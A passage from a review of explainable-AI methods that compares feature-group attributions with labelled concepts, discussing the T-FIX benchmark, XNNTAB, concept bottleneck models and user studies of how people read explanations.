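Language models can explain a prediction in sentences instead of groups. Havaldar, You and colleagues (2025) extended the benchmark to such explanations in *T-FIX*. They kept five of the six tasks, replaced the chest x-ray task with predicting cardiac arrest and sepsis, and worked with ten experts in medicine, cosmology and psychology.

The criteria are now statements, for example that being over 65 makes sepsis progress faster and kill more often. A language model drafted each list from the research literature, and the experts deleted, added and revised items. They left about 90 percent of the drafts unchanged. That saved them time, but experts who start from a plausible list may overlook what it omits.

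Another language model, GPT-5-mini, scores each explanation in four stages. First, it splits the text into separate claims and merges repeated ones. Second, it rejects claims that the input doesn't support or that don't explain the prediction (about 23 percent of them). Third, it collects the remaining claims that relate to each criterion and judges whether together they match it completely (1), partly (0.5) or not at all (0). Fourth, it gives each claim the highest score of any criterion the claim relates to, or 0 if the claim was rejected or relates to none. The explanation's score is the average over all its claims, so five claims that score 1, 1, 0.5, 0 and 0 give 0.5.

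In a 2026 revision of the paper, Havaldar and colleagues tested six language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that were available that January. They asked each model for explanations in four ways, using about 100 cases per task.

| Task | Lowest average score | Highest average score |
|---|---|---|
| Maps of matter | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| Supernovae | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| Politeness | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Emotion | 0.66 | 0.92 |
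| Gallbladder surgery | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Cardiac arrest | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| Sepsis | 0.30 | 0.56 |

Medical explanations scored lowest, and no model was consistently the best. Asking the models to reason step by step or to question themselves did not reliably help.

Explanations could score well on expert alignment even when the answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini's explanations of supernova data scored 0.89, the highest of any model on that task, but it identified only 19 percent of the objects correctly. On sepsis, it was right 62 percent of the time, but its explanations scored 0.41. Across tasks, most correlations between accuracy and expert alignment were weak or not statistically significant. A weak link remains possible because, with 100 cases, the analysis had an 86 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 but only a 17 percent chance of detecting one of 0.1.

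An astronomer could therefore read a well-argued explanation that cites the right considerations but supports an answer that is probably wrong. T-FIX measures whether the stated reasons are ones an expert would give, which is one kind of plausibility, but not whether those reasons produced the answer. The original benchmark's FIXScore divides by the number of features, so omissions lower it. T-FIX loses this useful property by dividing by the number of claims instead. An explanation with one good claim can score 1 even if it leaves out everything else that mattered.

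Havaldar and colleagues checked the automatic scoring on 35 explanations. The annotators, co-authors trained by the experts, judged its stages 87 to 94 percent accurate. They agreed moderately with each other on the last two checks (Cohen's kappa of about 0.4). The experts also reviewed 10 to 20 scored examples per task and largely agreed with the labels, though the medical prompts needed more revision first. When two other language models scored three of the tasks, the best and worst models were mostly the same.

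### Learned concepts for tables

Models for tabular data can also learn their own combinations of features, which then need names. TabCBM, introduced by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues in 2023, treats a concept as a nonlinear function of a subset of correlated columns and can learn it with or without concept labels, according to *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024). In *XNNTAB*, Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) apply a sparse autoencoder to a network trained on a table and predict from a weighted sum of the directions it finds. Software then tries to name each direction with a rule that describes the cases in which it is most active. On census data, one rule is "not married, aged 22 or under, and working at most 32 hours a week". The model's F1 score on that data was 0.795, compared with 0.815 for XGBoost and 0.782 for logistic regression. The software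 accepts a rule only if the direction is strongly active for every training case the rule covers, but the rule can miss many other cases in which the direction is strongly active. The census rule covers 38 percent of the 3,975 people for whom its direction is strongly active, so for most of them the name in the explanation would be false. The number of active directions per prediction ranged from about 3 for spam emails to 115 for types of forest. Elhadri and colleagues call the model fully interpretable, but acknowledge that the rules are post-hoc and that some directions have none.

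## What a feature group leaves out that a labelled concept contains

The census rule that XNNTAB attaches to one of its directions is false for most of the people it is supposed to describe. A heading such as "regularity" is rarely false, but it gives little information. Developers can fix a wrong explanation by correcting or withdrawing a claim, whereas an uninformative one needs more detail.

*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) borrows two terms from logic for this distinction. Soundness ("nothing but the truth") is how truthfully each part of an explanation describes the system, and completeness ("the whole truth") is how much of the system the explanation covers. An explanation is less sound if it describes a simpler method than the one the system uses, and less complete if it describes only part of the real method.

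An incomplete explanation becomes false when it is presented as complete. If InterpretCC's gate selects regularity because of a student's video use, it is true that the model used regularity but false that it used only regularity. Researchers can also confuse incomplete explanations with false ones. Swamy and colleagues write that self-explaining networks with learned concepts lack faithfulness because they cannot account for anything outside those concepts, which is a fault of completeness. Yet Swamy and colleagues also give these networks their top score for faithfulness.

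American credit rules require lenders to give accurate reasons, even if those reasons are uninformative. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Most applicants can work out what is missing, since they know how long they have lived at their address and can assume that it counted against them. They could not do this with "trade frequency", which covers four features of the credit record.

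### Two models with the same explanation

Suppose two models score how likely students are to pass. Regularity is +1 for a regular student and −1 for an irregular one, with an average of 0. Model A adds 0.3 times regularity to the score, and model B subtracts the same amount. A developer might get model B from a course where experienced professionals log in only when they need something, and pass anyway.

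| Model | Student | Group attribution | Concept value and its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Regular (+1) | Regularity: +0.3 | Regular: yes, +0.3 |
| A | Irregular (−1) | Regularity: −0.3 | Regular: no, −0.3 |
| B | Regular (+1) | Regularity: −0.3 | Regular: yes, −0.3 |
| B | Irregular (−1) | Regularity: +0.3 | Regular: no, +0.3 |

Suppose model A gives regular students higher scores and model B gives irregular students higher scores. A regular student under model A and an irregular student under model B can both get the explanation "regularity: +0.3". Both explanations are true, and both pass a removal test, because replacing regularity with its average lowers each score by 0.3. The test confirms the size of the contribution but doesn't show whether the model favours regularity or irregularity.

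A teacher who wants to advise the student needs to know whether the prediction came from model A or model B, because more regular study would raise the score under A and lower it under B. With only the group attribution, the teacher has to guess, and would probably guess A because most teachers expect regular study to help. If the model is B, the teacher would then miss its behaviour, despite being the person best placed to question it.

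Adding the concept value separates the two cases, since one student is "regular: yes" and the other "regular: no". The reader also needs the effect on the score, because a regular student is "regular: yes" under both models. If all four rows of the table are equally likely, identifying the right one takes two bits of information, or the answers to two yes-or-no questions. The group attribution and the concept value each supply one bit, and together they identify the row. An unsigned weight, such as the one InterpretCC gives each group, supplies neither bit in this example.

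Swamy and colleagues make this difference easy to miss by calling InterpretCC's groups "concepts".

### Correcting a value or editing the features

Suppose a radiologist sees a bone spur on a knee x-ray that the model has missed. In a concept bottleneck model, she can change "bone spur" from "absent" to "present", and the model recomputes the grade. If the model reports only that a group of pixels along the edge of the bone contributed little, she has no value to change. Removing those pixels would take away evidence, but she wants to add some. She would have to draw a spur on the x-ray and hope that the model recognised it.

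Removing a group also measures something different from correcting a concept. Under model A, removing regularity from a regular student's explanation lowers the score by 0.3, to what an average student would have scored. Changing the student from regular to irregular lowers it by 0.6.

A person can edit the features only if they can work out the correct values. A teacher who knows that the platform failed to log a student's sessions in weeks 2 and 3 could replace the 0 and the 1 with better numbers. But in the real course data, the regularity measures include how strongly a student's activity repeats by hour and by weekday. A teacher may be sure that a student works every evening and still not know what number to enter.

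For credit data, editing features can be better than correcting a concept, because records show whether a payment was late, while a label such as "reliable borrower" would be a loan officer's opinion. Losing the ability to correct concepts also matters less if people rarely use it, as in the study of doctors using a model for skin conditions.

### The systems side by side

The table compares the main systems. "Input only" means a person can change the data and rerun the model, but cannot correct the explanation and have the model use the correction.

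| System | Human input needed | What a reader gets | What the design guarantees | What a person can correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck (knees, birds) | Concept names, and concept labels for the training examples | A value for each concept | The answer depends on the input only through these values | Any concept value |
| Bottleneck with a side channel | The same | The same values, without the side channel's numbers | Nothing about how much the values matter | Any concept value, though the side channel may outweigh it |
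| Label-free bottleneck, bottleneck from learned directions, AnyBottle | Correct answers, and a check of machine-written names | A score for each concept | The answer depends on the input only through the scores; the names may be wrong | Any concept score |
| DCBM | Correct answers, and a look at the clusters | The image's similarity to each cluster | The answer depends on the image only through the similarities | Unwanted clusters, by deleting them before the last layer is trained |
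| TCAV | Example pictures of each concept | The share of a class's images in which the concept raises the score | Nothing about a single prediction | Input only |
| ACE | A look at up to 25 clusters per class | Example segments, with a TCAV score for each cluster | Nothing about a single prediction | Input only |
| HU-MCD | A look at the clusters | Each cluster's contribution, and a remainder | Contributions and remainder add up to the class score | Input only |
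| FaCT | Correct answers, and a check of the important concepts' names | Each concept's contribution | Contributions add up to the class score | A concept's strength, for example by deleting it |
| Two-layer credit model | 23 grouping decisions, and rules on the direction of 16 features | Each subscale's risk and contribution, with the main steps behind the largest | Contributions and a constant reproduce the prediction | Input only, but every feature is open to checking |
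| InterpretCC with groups | One grouping decision per feature | The selected groups and their weights | Unselected groups cannot reach the experts, but they can affect the gate | Input only |
| groupShapley | A grouping, which can be made after training | A signed number for each group | Exact values add up to the prediction minus the average | Input only |
| FeatureSHAP | Little, since software divides the prompt | A score for each segment | Scores add up to 1 | Input only |
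| Sum-of-Parts | Correct answers | Groups of patches or words, with contributions | Contributions add up to the score, but the whole input affects the choice of groups | Input only |
| XNNTAB | Correct answers | Each direction's contribution, often with a rule as its name | The prediction is a weighted sum of the directions | A direction's strength, though its name may be wrong |

Systems that report groups of features mostly fail by being uninformative. An exact groupShapley value gives the size and sign of a group's contribution, but it does not show what values the group's features had in that case, and opposite effects inside the group can cancel. FeatureSHAP can show that a sentence in a prompt mattered without showing how it changed the output. Sum-of-Parts shows where the evidence was in a picture, but not what that evidence was. The credit model loses the least information of these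 systems, because a reader can trace each contribution to a threshold on a single feature.

Systems that report concepts make more specific claims, so they can be wrong in more ways. A concept's score can come from the wrong part of the image, as in the bird models and possibly DCBM. A machine-written name may not fit what the score measures, as in label-free bottlenecks, AnyBottle and XNNTAB. If the model has a side channel, the concept values may be correct but leave out most of what determined the answer.

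ACE and TCAV scores can be both incomplete and misleading. They omit the size of a concept's effect, and because they rely on the slope at one point, they may be wrong about what would happen if the concept were removed altogether. InterpretCC doesn't show whether a feature group raises or lowers the prediction, and its claim to have used only the groups it reports can be false. FaCT's contributions are exact, but they mean little to a reader until someone names the concepts correctly. HU-MCD also leaves part of the prediction unexplained, but it reports how much.

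### Whether listing the features restores what is missing

A defender of feature groups could reply that a developer can easily supply the missing value by displaying the features under each heading. This works in the two-model example, where a teacher who sees "regularity: +0.3" beside a regularity of +1 can work out that the model rewards regular study.

Explaining a prediction with a feature group works less well when the group has several features, because the teacher has to guess which property of them mattered. Suppose a student logged in for 6, 0, 1 and 5 sessions over four weeks, and the regularity group raised the predicted risk of failing by 0.35. One model might add 0.35 because two of the weeks had almost no sessions, and another because the total of 12 is low. The teacher sees the uneven counts, concludes that the student is irregular and recommends three sessions every week.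 That would lower the predicted risk under the first model but not under the second, because the total would still be 12.

Attributions for individual weeks would help tell these models apart, but a reader who needs them must again read an explanation made of input features. This may be acceptable for a short list, which the teachers in Swamy and colleagues' study generally preferred to groups. One student's list had two measurements, the time between quiz attempts and the total time spent on problems, and graphs compared both with the averages for passing and failing students. With GPT-4's "interaction patterns" group, a teacher would have to make sense of 22 features to recover the missing value.

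This reply mostly fails for images. Displaying a group's pixels shows the radiologist a highlighted patch of bone, which would look the same whether the model had detected a spur there or had counted a smooth edge as evidence against one. She can judge for herself whether a spur is present, but she can't tell from the highlighting whether the model detected one.

### Whether a leaky concept is worse than a plain group

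Another objection is that a concept value is useful only if it means what its name suggests. When concept scores carry information beyond the concepts they name, a feature-group attribution may describe the model more faithfully.

A variation on model A shows that this can be true. Suppose the model still adds 0.3 times its regularity score, but the score is now 0.8 times the student's real regularity plus 0.2 times a quiz result, which is +1 for good marks and −1 for poor ones. A regular student with poor marks gets a regularity score of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which adds 0.18 to the prediction.

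| Explanation | Content |
|---|---|
| Concept | Regularity: 0.6, contributing +0.18 |
| Feature groups | Regularity: +0.24; assessment: −0.06 |

The concept explanation attributes everything to regularity, which hides the effect of the quiz marks. The group attributions, measured from an average of 0 for both inputs, correctly separate the two. The groups are therefore better for finding out which data affected the prediction.

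However, the teacher can check the score in the concept explanation. She knows that the student studies regularly, so she can see that something is wrong when the score is 0.6 instead of 1. She can also set the score to 1, which raises the contribution to 0.3 and removes the influence of the quiz marks. The feature group's "Regularity: +0.24" gives her nothing to compare with what she knows about the student. Researchers found the leakage in the bird models through similar checks, which are not possible for a feature group because its heading has no value to test.

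Plain groups can also leak, as InterpretCC's gate shows. The objection is strongest when bottlenecks with side channels or heavily leaking scores are compared with a fixed grouping that has exact contributions, such as the credit model's. Developers can also combine the two approaches by computing group attributions for each concept score. In the example, the regularity score of 0.6 would break down into +0.8 from the session data and −0.2 from the quiz.

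### How much detail people can use

Adding values, directions and features makes an explanation longer, and readers may stop paying attention. Kulesza and colleagues tested this with 17 people without a background in computer science. A music recommender found artists through listeners with similar tastes, then chose songs by combining the votes of 100 decision trees. Participants listened to up to eight recommended songs, read explanations on paper and said why they thought the system had chosen each song.

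| Explanation | How it described the choice of song | Similar listeners shown | Overview of the process | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | Sample of the real trees | 15 | Yes | Three of the four best scores for understanding; most trusted |
| Medium on both | One tree that imitated the 100 | 10 | No | Mostly low scores |
| Sound but incomplete | Sample of the real trees | 5 | No | Some of the worst scores |
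| Unsound but complete | A rule with one feature | 15 | Yes | Second-best average score; the three lowest trust ratings |

The longest and most accurate explanations worked best, although the researchers had expected the medium version to be the best compromise. Participants given the two more complete versions were the most likely to find the effort worthwhile. Understanding was still imperfect, with a highest score of 8.4 on a scale from 0 to 10 that counted correct statements minus incorrect ones.

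Participants also filled gaps with their own assumptions. All of them at some point thought the recommender had information it lacked, such as the singer's tone of voice, although every version included a full list of the features. They also barely distinguished accuracy from completeness, rating the two an average of only 1.5 points apart on a 21-point scale, even when an explanation was high in one and low in the other.

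These results count against a true but bare heading such as "regularity", which most resembles the sound but incomplete version. The evidence is weak, because each version had only four or five readers. The sound explanations were also complicated, and people who read them asked for clarification more often, a problem that a one-word heading would not cause. In its comment on credit notices, the CFPB advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant. It also accepts choosing the reasons by comparing the applicant's score on each factor with the average, which would correct the flaw in how the credit model ranks its subscales.

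More specific explanations can also mislead people about how good a model is. Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, showed 33 people a simulated system that judged whether scenes near railway tracks were dangerous. The system explained each decision with similar pictures instead of words. For a person walking on the tracks, some explanations showed only people walking on tracks, while others showed people doing various things there. The varied pictures suggest a broader concept, "being on the tracks", which is arguably a better reason for calling a scene dangerous. But participants rated the system lower with the varied pictures than with the specific ones, and about as low as when every picture showed the same wrong action.

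In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) then ran a similar experiment with 59 people, in which the explanatory pictures either kept or varied four features of the original scene. Pictures that all had the same background implied that the system had used the background, which should not matter, to judge the danger. Such a system might fail at a different location. The instructions had warned participants that pictures could be too similar.

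Keeping the person's distance from the tracks the same raised the system's average rating by 11.6 points out of 100, compared with 8.2 points for the direction the person faced and 6.2 for the action. Keeping the background the same made no significant difference overall, though 14 participants preferred identical backgrounds and five clearly preferred varied ones. When the pictures varied in distance, the most important feature, participants gave higher ratings if the background stayed the same, even though it was irrelevant.

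Müller and Klausing suggest that participants judged whether the features in the pictures were relevant to danger, rather than considering what the system had used. Railway experts might do better, and ratings do not directly measure understanding. But the pictures had no labels, so participants had to notice the repeated background themselves and work out what it implied. People must do the same with ACE's clusters and with any other explanation that shows examples without naming what they have in common.
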